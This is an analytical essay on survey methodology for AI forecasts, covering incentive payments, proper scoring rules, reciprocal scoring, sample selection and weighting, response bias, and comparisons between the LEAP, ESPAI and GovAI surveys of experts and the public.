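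*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people were paid small amounts for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and people often recognised when they didn't know the answer. Some people who give a confident date for AGI in an unpaid poll might likewise choose "don't know" if they were paid for admitting it.

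One objection is that the paid answers are the artificial ones. *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a blog post about the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, argues that real elections resemble the unpaid condition because voters earn nothing for being right. By the same reasoning, unpaid polls may better predict how people will vote on AI regulation. A worker deciding whether to retrain has money at stake, so that decision is closer to the paid condition. Comparing what two groups believe requires paid answers, or at least the same kind of answer from both groups.

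Many respondents may have no existing belief for payment to reveal. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, political scientists widely accept that people construct many survey answers on the spot. The results of Prior and colleagues fit this. Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics, but they changed the answers of knowledgeable people, who had slanted their unpaid answers the most.

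If AI forecasts work the same way, payment would change the experts' answers more than the public's, and unpaid surveys would distort the expert figure more, although the usual worry is about the public. The parallel is loose, because questions about the future of AI have no known answers. Also, a paid layperson with half an hour can read up on the subject, which the respondents in 2004 and 2008 could not.

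### A payment that makes honesty the best policy

Paying for correct answers works for a question about the unemployment rate, but a forecast of 30% is neither correct nor incorrect, so organisers need a formula, called a scoring rule, to score it. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

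The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, write it so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (y − x)².

Here *y* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system has a 30% chance of passing some test by the end of next year. The table shows what she can expect from each of five possible answers.

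| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score, given her 30% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| **30%** | 0.51 | 0.91 | **0.79** |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The honest answer is best, and this holds for any belief. If she believes *p*, her expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

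She controls only the last term, which is zero when *y* equals *p*. As with the forecasts of the LEAP panel's vote, the best answer depends on the penalty. If the organisers subtracted the absolute difference between *y* and *x*, she would expect 0.58 from honestly answering 30% and 0.70 from falsely answering 0%.

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantities with a related rule. For a quantity such as the share of working hours that involve AI, respondents usually give low, middle and high figures, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the low figure, the rule penalises an overestimate three times as heavily as an equal underestimate, and for the high figure it does the reverse. Respondents therefore minimise their expected penalty on the low figure by choosing one that they think the true value has a 75% chance of exceeding.

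Proper scoring rules give the best forecast the highest expected score, but they provide little incentive to search for it. In the example, reporting 40% instead of 30% lowers the expected score from 0.79 to 0.78. If a full point were worth $100, a forecaster who spent another hour correcting that error would gain an average of $1.

The rules are also hard to check. Murphy and colleagues adjust scores for the difficulty of each question before awarding prizes, and left the full specification of the method to later updates. Few respondents could work out that the rules reward honest answers, so most have to trust the institute on this.

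### Prizes for the top few

Honest forecasts maximise a forecaster's expected payment only if payment rises in proportion to the score. Organisers often prefer to give one large prize because it attracts more attention and is simpler to administer, but this weakens the incentive to forecast honestly.

Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. By her own estimate, exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning, but it makes her forecast worse.

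Some contestants do submit forecasts chosen to win rather than to report their beliefs. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honest forecasting strictly best. They get around this with a lottery in which a better score relative to the other forecasters gives a better chance of winning.

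Murphy and colleagues concede in a footnote that large prizes for the top performers could encourage extreme forecasts. If prizes went to the best few in each group, members of the public would have more reason to gamble than superforecasters, because each would have about 1,400 rivals rather than about 60. On a question about AI, a gamble could be an answer far above or below the group's median. Such gambles would have little effect on the median if they went in both directions, but would shift it if most people gambled on the same unlikely outcome.

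### Paying today for a forecast of 2050

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 before 2050, and a prize paid that much later motivates hardly anyone. LEAP includes questions about both near and distant dates, partly to learn whether people who are accurate in the short term hold different long-term views. That helps readers decide whom to trust, but forecasters still receive no reward soon for their long-term answers.

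*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a way to pay forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's instead of with the actual outcome. The organisers divide good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close she comes to the median forecast of another group. If she expects that group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

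Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on a lazy answer. The researchers imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if their answers match. Agreement on any of the three numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always works hard, that the prize is worth the effort and that hard workers will reach the same answer, only agreement on 500 million is stable.

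To test the method in practice, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after checks for comprehension, speed and contradictory answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers told one random group that nobody would score their forecasts, another that the most accurate would win $100 under a Brier rule, and a third that the prize would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters also took part under the Brier rule.

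| Group | People | Median error, relative to the unscored group | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Brier rule | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, Brier rule | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Lower numbers mean smaller errors. Zero is the average of the unscored group, and the unit is that group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its results varied. The unscored group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

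Both scored groups beat the unscored one, and reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier rule on this measure. On a second measure, which also covered the low and high estimates, the Brier rule did slightly better (p = 0.03). The incentive improved the median by about 0.2. The superforecasters worked more than three times as long as people with the same kind of incentive and were another 0.3 ahead of them, so most of the difference between the groups remained under a common payment rule.

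Murphy and colleagues cite this study as evidence that LEAP's accuracy prizes work. The study is a preprint, and Karger is also one of LEAP's authors. Its questions concerned events less than four weeks away, and the $100 bonuses went to the five best forecasters. Prizes like this can reward exaggerated forecasts. The study supports paying for accuracy on short-term questions, but it is little evidence that payment improves forecasts about AI in 2050.

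In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecast of American COVID-19 deaths was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. In fact, just under 379,000 Americans died of it in 2020, and almost 317,000 more had died by late September 2021. Agreement between independent teams is weak evidence that either is right. Afterwards, 7 of the 19 people who completed a questionnaire admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average they put the difference at only 15%.

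Reciprocal scoring would face a further problem with AI forecasts because some experts have private information. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model would score best by ignoring it, unless she thinks the other group knows about it too. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they know, but a confidentiality agreement would prevent that. Several LEAP panelists already skip questions because of inside information.

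Reciprocal scoring could also distort a comparison between groups. If organisers paid the public to match superforecasters, as in the 2021 experiment, people would try to guess the superforecasters' views of AI. The two groups' published forecasts would become more similar even if their beliefs still differed. LEAP did not use the method in its first three rounds, but Murphy and colleagues list it as an option for later rounds.

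### What LEAP pays and how long people spend

LEAP pays every respondent a flat fee and adds prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The flat fees in the first three rounds differed greatly between groups:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2,000 a year | $1,000 a year | $8 a survey |
| Fee per monthly survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median minutes per survey | 44 | 90 | 29 |
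| Fee per hour at that pace | about $227 | about $56 | about $17 |

The hourly figures are upper estimates, because the survey software stops timing when a respondent leaves the page, even to do research. Murphy and colleagues' own figure for the public's pay is $13.71 an hour, which implies about 35 minutes per survey.

Superforecasters earned half the experts' fee but spent twice as long on the task. More of their explanations ran to over 100 words (47%, against 25% of the experts'). Pay therefore does not explain the difference in effort. Superforecasters may enjoy forecasting, or feel they have a reputation to protect. The experts' higher fee probably served to get busy people to take part.

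The public's 29 minutes is long for an opinion poll; the Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen minutes in its regular panel surveys. But it was still a third of the superforecasters' time for the same five or six questions. Giving everyone the same questionnaire doesn't ensure that they put the same work into their answers.

### Does low effort make the public look slower?

LEAP respondents can forecast by dragging points on a chart that often includes the baseline. Someone in a hurry might leave the points near the baseline and so forecast very little progress.

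The question about working hours shows how common this would have to be. A quarter of the experts answered 9% or less for 2030. Suppose a third of the public left the forecast at the 2% baseline and everyone else answered just like the experts. The share of the public at 9% or below would then be

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2,

so the public's median would be 9%. The actual median was 10%, which would take slightly fewer careless people.

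The institute found far fewer low-effort respondents. It excluded 35 members of the public (2.5%) and 2 experts, who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and also wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. Even if all 35 had given the lowest forecasts on every question, removing them would have moved the public's median up only about 18 places in a ranking of some 1,400 answers.

The exclusion rule is lenient, so it can't show how many of the remaining respondents made only a moderate effort. Someone who finished in five minutes but typed eleven words per explanation stayed in. The institute required both signs of carelessness before excluding anyone because panelists who skip questions on which they have inside information also finish quickly.

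Murphy and colleagues came closer to testing the claim by comparing some public panelists' accuracy scores in other studies with their LEAP forecasts. If careless or unskilled respondents were lowering the public's forecasts, the more accurate panelists should have predicted more progress.

On questions about AI-discovered drugs, the Millennium Prize problems, AI's electricity use and driverless taxi trips, the more accurate forecasters tended to expect slower progress. They also tended to expect more private investment in AI and more use of AI companions. All these relationships were weak, with rank correlations from −0.2 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Even at 0.27, accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts ranked. Replacing the public's less accurate forecasters with copies of the more accurate ones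 would therefore modestly lower the public's forecast on some questions and raise it on others.

This is fairly good evidence that poor forecasting skill doesn't explain why the public generally forecasts slower AI progress. It is weaker evidence about effort, because a forecaster of any skill level can rush a survey or answer it carefully. The panel also consisted largely of people who had worked hard in earlier studies. If nearly all of them made a decent effort, a link between effort and forecasts would be hard to detect within the panel, even if it were strong among Americans in general.

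The institute could test the effect of effort more directly by using its existing data to check whether members of the public who spent longer on a survey forecast faster progress. An experiment would be better, because people who choose to spend longer may differ in other ways. If the institute offered a random half of the public the experts' fee and the median forecast for working hours rose from 10% towards the experts' 18%, low effort would explain part of the gap. If the median stayed at 10%, either the public really expects less or an extra $159 is not enough to make people think harder.

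## Who counts as the public, an expert or a superforecaster

Better pay and more effort can't fix a survey that reaches the wrong people. Organisers choose the population they want to describe, then find a list of names that roughly covers it. Some people on the list reply, and analysts may weight the replies to make up for those who are missing. Each step can make the forecast wrong, because people left off the list can't answer, people on it may ignore the invitation, and weighting helps only if similar people did reply.

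The table shows these steps for ESPAI's 2023 edition, as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and for the three LEAP groups, as described by Murphy and colleagues.

| Group | Population meant | List | Answered | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI experts | AI researchers | Authors at six AI venues, with 18,459 working email addresses | 2,778 | None |
| LEAP experts | People policymakers would consult about AI | 4,013 people in four fields, plus people whom respondents recommended | 339 | Seven traits, and each field counts equally |
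| LEAP public | American adults | About 2,600 engaged participants in earlier studies, plus later additions | 1,400 | Age, gender, race, income, education and party |
| LEAP superforecasters | Unusually accurate forecasters | 67 people from one company's list | 60 | None |

### Authors at AI conferences

One advantage of ESPAI's list is that nobody at AI Impacts has to judge who is an expert. AI Impacts writes to everyone who published at one of the six venues in the chosen year and whose address it can find. But this rule counts a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same as the head of a laboratory. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, while the experts in LEAP's first survey averaged 12 years of experience.

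The list also misses people who don't publish. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest edition because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since most of these researchers would never be invited. The list also led AI Impacts to invite some people by mistake. Nearly a quarter of the 2,052 responses came from outside the population it wanted to describe, and it kept 1,580 after removing them.

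Even a flawed list of experts to sample from is better than none. Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about a half and another at at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many do.

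### Does a 10% response rate matter?

ESPAI's response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in the newest edition. Part of the fall may come from how AI Impacts counts, because the 15% excludes 1,607 addresses that failed. With those included, the 2023 rate was 14%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to critics in AI Impacts' FAQ that such response rates are normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

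A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI before 2045 and half expect it later. If 20% of the early half and 10% of the late half reply, the overall response rate is 15%, but two thirds of the replies come from people who expect HLMI early. The response rate would also be 15% if 15% of each half replied. The response rate alone is therefore weak evidence about bias, which depends on whether people's forecasts influence their decision to reply.

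AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that substantially more people replied, and extended the offer to everyone. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Completion matters because people who respond to a survey may still skip its forecasting questions. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, 524 of 2,652 researchers responded (20%), but 214 of them didn't answer the forecasting questions. After other exclusions, 296 people remained, or 11% of those contacted. Some questionnaires were missing questions because of a technical error, which may explain part of the loss.

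To look for bias in 2023, AI Impacts collected demographic details of many researchers who hadn't replied. Women responded at 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If they made up two fifths of everyone invited, they would be about a third of the respondents, and the published date would be too late by roughly

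(0.40 − 0.34) × 11 ≈ 0.7 years.

This is a small error, and it runs against the usual suspicion that the survey makes AI look too close.

Sarma and colleagues write that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, while other critics think that people worried about AI are the most likely to reply. Grace agrees that researchers working on AI safety probably take part more often, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both for the whole sample and for those who had thought little or very little about these effects.

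The comparison is good evidence about the risk figure but weaker evidence about dates. Enthusiasts and worriers disagree about whether advanced AI will be good, but both may expect it soon, and both have a reason to open an email about the future of AI. The median risk is also insensitive to modest changes in who replied, because by Grace's calculation the answer at the 45th percentile was also 5%.

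Some people refuse to answer because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of nonrespondents, though Grace doubts the share is that high. Even at 10%, the effect would be limited. Of every 100 people contacted in 2023, 15 replied and 85 didn't, so 8.5 would have refused over their views. If all 8.5 expected HLMI later than every respondent, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the published answers. The bias could be large only if views also influenced many of the people who never opened the email.

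AI Impacts concludes that massive bias is unlikely, which seems right for the authors on its list. In the 2019 survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. The survey's analysts didn't find the difference worrying. But the newest ESPAI also had too few company staff, so the "AI researchers" in these surveys come disproportionately from universities.

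### Experts whom policymakers would consult

LEAP's organisers tried to recruit the people policymakers, business leaders and others would be most likely to consult about AI. They gathered names from lists of highly cited authors, economics conferences, AI companies and policy institutes, and added people on *Time* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI. Respondents could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

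This covers more kinds of expertise than ESPAI but leaves more to the organisers' judgment, such as deciding which think tanks lead the discussion. Response rates also differed across the four fields. Murphy and colleagues count 96 participants from 881 people listed in policy (11%) and 57 from 1,640 in industry (3%). The rates in computer science and economics were between 8% and 9%.

The weighting gives each field a quarter of the total, although no census of AI experts justifies counting economists as much as computer scientists. This choice probably matters little. The researchers compared every pair of fields across the forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. But each field has only 68 to 119 respondents, so the tests could easily miss a moderate disagreement.

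Two other differences between those invited and those who replied are larger:

| | Invited | Answered the first survey | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of improving the world, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The institute defined ties to the movement broadly, including anyone whose employer had received money connected with it and anyone working on AI safety. People with such ties were twice as common among respondents as among those invited. After weighting, each counted on average about a third as much as a respondent without such ties. The weights also made each lab employee count a little more than twice as much as someone who worked elsewhere.

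Weighting hardly changed the results, so respondents with and without ties to the movement probably hold similar views on most questions. If those with ties had given rapid progress a 35% chance on average and everyone else had given it 18%, the unweighted average would be about 23% and the weighted average 20%, a visible shift. The absence of such a shift is fairly strong evidence that the movement's supporters don't drive LEAP's results.

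The evidence about lab staff is weaker. If 8% of all 339 experts work at top labs, that is about 27 people, and weighting their answers to represent the many colleagues who didn't reply assumes that those colleagues would have answered similarly. But employees who have seen the strongest unreleased systems may have the most reason not to reply, because a forecast could reveal something confidential, and giving more weight to the staff who did answer can't make up for what the others know.

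LEAP can also lose people after they join. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4% between the second and third. The institute's comparison with the invited experts covers the first round, before these losses.

### Three ways to find the public

For Elon University's poll of Americans, the polling company Ipsos drew on a probability-based panel, which it recruits from random telephone numbers and home addresses. Ipsos invites the selected households by telephone or post, and people can decline but can't volunteer. It lends a computer and an internet connection to people who have neither, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *research methodologies*.

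People sign themselves up for opt-in platforms, usually to earn money. GovAI found its 2018 respondents through an online polling platform, and LEAP found its public respondents on a similar one, CloudResearch Connect. The institute that runs LEAP then narrowed the pool by inviting people who had been highly engaged in its earlier multi-week projects. It later recruited more people with only a high school education and more Republicans over 50, because its first invitations had brought in too few of both.

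About half of those invited agreed to take part, a far higher rate than ESPAI's, but this is less impressive because most of the self-selection had happened before the institute sent its invitations. The panelists had already joined a survey platform, taken on a long forecasting project and worked hard at it, whereas researchers needed only to have published a paper to be invited to ESPAI.

Toby Walsh's non-experts were readers of an article about AI, so they had selected themselves by interest in the subject. No figure shows how much they differed from other people, but a recent Harvard event on existential risk from AI gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. Beforehand, the organisers asked the audience a version of ESPAI's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and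 a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several reasons for the gap besides self-selection. The audience chose from bands while researchers wrote a number, only the event's question mentioned unimpeded development, and the surveys were more than two years of AI progress apart. Time probably explains little of the gap, because the researchers' mean had reached only about 18% by December 2024, so most of it must come from the audience and the wording. A headline would be unlikely to call that audience "the public", but article readers have been given similar labels.

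### What weighting can't repair

The institute weights both its expert and public samples by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, such as education, then does the same for the next, such as age. Adjusting for age may slightly upset the match on education, so the analyst repeats the process until the sample matches on all the traits at once.

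This works if people who share those traits give similar answers whether or not they took part. An interest in forecasting breaks the rule. Suppose researchers ask what share of working hours will involve AI in 2030, and that 40% of adults are graduates. A panel has recruited only people who are interested in forecasting, most of them graduates:

| | Share of adults | Share of panel | Share after weighting | Average forecast |
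|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, interested | 10% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Graduates, not interested | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Non-graduates, interested | 6% | 30% | 60% | 16% |
| Non-graduates, not interested | 54% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The panel's average forecast is 18.8% before weighting and 17.6% after it, but the true average for all adults is 9.2%. Weighting corrected the excess of graduates but not the much larger error that comes from the panel's interest in forecasting. Also weighting by age and party would not help, because everyone on the panel is interested in forecasting, whatever their age or party. An analyst who saw the average move by only about one point might wrongly conclude that the sample was already representative.

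Real panels are less extreme than this, and nobody knows whether people interested in forecasting expect more or less AI progress than other people. To correct for interest, the institute would need to know how common it is among Americans, which the census doesn't measure. The institute could find out by asking a randomly recruited panel, like the one Ipsos runs, a few LEAP questions and one about interest in forecasting. If people of similar age, education and party gave similar answers to the LEAP questions on both panels, interest would not be a serious problem.

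Murphy and colleagues computed the best-known LEAP result, a tally of how often the public expects less progress than the experts, using significance tests on unweighted answers. They plan to add weights later, but for now the tally doesn't correct for who ended up on each panel, including the surplus of experts with ties to Effective Altruism.

### Careless answers

Opt-in platforms also attract people who click through a survey for the fee. The 2021 experiment on paying forecasters excluded 13% of its online recruits through checks for this. LEAP excluded only 2.5% of its public participants, but its rule was lenient and it had picked engaged people to start with. Experts make similar mistakes. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 7% of respondents gave probabilities that fell as the years went by.

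Careless answers do the most damage when the honest answer is rare. If 2% of people believe that AGI already exists, and a tenth of the sample ticks yes or no at random, the poll will report

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.

Careless answers affect medians less than means. Suppose a tenth of LEAP's public had picked a random number between 0 and 100 for the share of working hours. Most of those numbers would be above the group's median of 10%, so they would raise the median, but only to about the 54th percentile of the careful answers. Random answers therefore could not explain why the public's median was below the experts' 18%. People who left the slider at the baseline would lower the median.

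False answers that respondents give about themselves are harder to spot. Pollsters weight responses by the age, education and party that people report, without verifying them. If the panel has too few Republicans over 50, a 25-year-old who falsely claims to be one may be counted as several people.

### Superforecasters

The superforecasters in LEAP come from a list kept by the company Good Judgment Inc. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Others did very well on the company's public website, which, like the tournament, deals mostly with geopolitics. The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. The analysts don't weight the superforecasters' answers, and there is no larger population for the group to match.

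In any one year, some people reach the top 2% of forecasters by luck. If luck alone had put superforecasters there, their scores would have fallen back towards the average in the following years. A 2015 study that Murphy and colleagues cite found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which means the label reflects real skill.

Superforecasters' skill may carry over to AI because much of it arguably doesn't depend on the subject. A good forecaster looks up how often similar things have happened, adjusts for what is different this time and avoids claiming more certainty than she has. The superforecasters in the 2021 experiment also did best on questions that included oil prices and the weather, though all the questions were about events no more than a month ahead.

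Accuracy over short periods says little about how someone will judge a decade. Take a breakthrough that has a 5% chance of happening in any three months. One forecaster correctly says 5% and another says 2%. Under the Brier score the second loses only (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009 points a question on average, which a tournament would struggle to detect. If both assume that the chance stays constant, the first gives the breakthrough an 87% chance within ten years:

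1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The second gives it 55%. A tournament might rank them as equals even though their ten-year forecasts differ by 32 points. The chance probably won't stay constant either, and quarterly questions about elections and wars rarely test whether someone can tell when a trend is speeding up. Forecasters mostly do well on those questions by expecting things to stay as they are.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, about 80 superforecasters expected less AI progress than a small group of experts did. Both groups significantly underestimated progress by 2025, so the experts' forecasts were probably more accurate. The sample was small, and people who always expect rapid progress will look accurate in a period of rapid progress, whether or not they are good forecasters. Still, the superforecasters' record on AI questions is no reason to prefer them to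 the experts.

### What a gap between two groups of volunteers means

A published gap between the experts and the public combines their real disagreement with the errors from selecting each group:

published gap = real gap + error in the expert figure − error in the public figure.

The errors in the two samples cancel out only if they are equal, and they may not be. The LEAP public consists of people who enjoy forecasting enough to spend weeks on it. A smaller share of the experts replied, and many of the lab staff on the original list did not take part.

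The experts' forecast for working hours was 18% and the public panel's was 10%. The real gap between experts and ordinary Americans seems more likely to be wider than eight points than to be zero, because the panel's interest in the subject may bring its forecasts closer to the experts'. A gap of zero is possible, but it would mean that Americans with no interest in forecasting expect almost twice as much use of AI at work as the enthusiasts on the panel do. The gap could also be wider if the missing lab staff expect faster adoption than the experts who answered.

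The direction of this gap is therefore more reliable than its size. Where the two medians are close, such as the forecasts of 3 hours and 3.4 hours for software tasks at the end of 2026, a small selection error in either group could change which median is higher. Repeating the survey with the same panels would not reveal the error, because the same kinds of people would be missing each time.

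## Comparisons between separate surveys

LEAP asked its experts and its public panel the same questions. The best-known evidence that the public expects human-level AI sooner than experts do is weaker, because it takes the public's date from one survey and the experts' date from another. The gap between those dates can still be informative if the differences between the surveys are minor, or if they make a real gap look smaller. Each difference has to be checked separately.

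### An American 2026 against the researchers' 2061

YouGov ran GovAI's survey from 6 to 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people and kept a sample of 2,000 that matched American adults on gender, age, race and education. The median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI calculated that the public gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, and compared this with 2061, the equivalent date from the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

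The two surveys differ in at least five ways. GovAI's survey used a definition that was easier to meet, asked only about fixed years, and took place two years later. Its calculation left out the survey weights, and its 50% date falls before the first year in the question. Most of these differences either have no effect on the gap or make it look smaller than it is.

GovAI dropped the weights because they caused problems in estimating the margin of error. This barely changes the average ten-year answer, which is 54.1% with the weights and 54.4% without them. The early date also matters little, because the average curve has to cross 50% between 2018 and 2028.

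The two-year difference in timing also seems to matter little. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of researchers, run by some of the people who had run GovAI's survey. They recomputed the 2016 answers with their own method and got a 50% date of 2058, compared with 2060 for the 2019 answers. Researchers asked in 2018 would presumably have given about the same date.

A less-discussed mismatch is that GovAI surveyed Americans, while the researchers came from 43 countries. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If GovAI had compared the American public with researchers educated in North America, the experts' date would have been 2090, and the gap would have been 64 years instead of 35.

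The answer format probably also makes the gap look smaller than it is. In 2019, researchers who named years gave waits about 43% shorter than those who gave probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports them as 57% shorter, but this misreads a coefficient of −0.570 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57, the waits were 57% as long. If the combined date of 2060 lies about midway between the dates from the two formats, researchers who had answered only GovAI's kind of question would have given a date around 2070.

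### How much did the easier definition matter?

Of the differences listed, only the definition clearly has the opposite effect, since people should expect an easier event sooner. GovAI thought the gap was too large for the definition to explain and pointed to a pilot survey with similar answers.

GovAI ran the pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. A straight line between the first two answers reaches 50% in about 2030. That is within the range of years people considered, so an early public date doesn't depend on extrapolating backwards. But the pilot also used an easier definition than the researchers' one, so neither survey collected public forecasts under the researchers' definition.

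Surveys that give experts easier definitions provide better evidence. The 2019 survey did this with a definition close to GovAI's. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) also did this, using wording from the questionnaire behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

| Asked in | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
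| 2017 (Walsh) | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI researchers), 2065 (robotics researchers) |
| 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

The dates are nearly the same even though the definitions differ a great deal. Walsh's respondents also only chose years for set probabilities, a format that gives earlier dates, so his 2061 is, if anything, too early. Many researchers may have skimmed the definition and dated their general idea of human-level AI. Whatever the reason, they would probably have given a date near 2060 under GovAI's wording too. This is a stronger defence of GovAI's comparison than either of the reasons GovAI gave, but it is hard to reconcile with the huge gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. That gap suggests that mentioning occupations changes researchers' answers more than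 making the definition more or less demanding does.

The test is imperfect because the 2019 wording compares machines with people who do a task for a living, while GovAI's compares them with the median human. Also, GovAI's only example of a task was answering the common-sense questions that travel agents would ask, which may have made HLMI sound like a good chatbot. The 2019 survey pointed researchers to a database of the tasks in current occupations.

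Lay people might also react more strongly to a definition than researchers do. The largest definition effect in ESPAI came from asking about occupations instead of tasks, which made the researchers' predicted wait 2.7 to 4.1 times as long. Even if the researchers' definition had lengthened the public's eight-year wait by the same factor, the public's date would have been between 2040 and 2051, which is still earlier than 2061.

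### Ten-year answers near the middle of the scale

The public's ten-year answers are a more serious problem. At the start of the survey, each respondent judged how likely five global risks from a list of 15 were to happen within ten years. The average answers ranged from 45% for harmful consequences of AI to 69% for natural disasters, with 49% for the use of weapons of mass destruction. The survey also asked five questions about whether the United States and China could cooperate on AI, using the same seven answer bands as the HLMI question, and the average answers ranged from 39% to 48%.

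The 54% figure for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) looks ordinary beside these other figures. Someone who gives a probability near the middle of the scale for any unfamiliar event will seem to expect HLMI very soon, whatever they think of AI.

People choosing "fifty-fifty" can't be the explanation, because 399 people chose the middle band for the ten-year question and the other 1,344 who gave a forecast still averaged 56%. But people can hedge without choosing the exact middle. Among those who gave a forecast, the median answer was the fourth of the seven bands for ten years, the fifth for 20 years and the sixth for 50. People who started in the middle and moved up one band for each later date would have produced this pattern.

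The 50-year answers are a better test of who expected HLMI sooner. The table compares the public's answers with the combined forecast of the researchers who answered in 2019 under the similar definition. The researchers' years are two years later than the public's, so the gaps are slightly too small.

| Years asked about | Public, median | Public, average | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (researchers: 2030) | 54% | 54% | 5% |
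| 2038 (researchers: 2040) | 70% | 70% | 18% |
| 2068 (researchers: 2070) | 88% | 80% | 63% |

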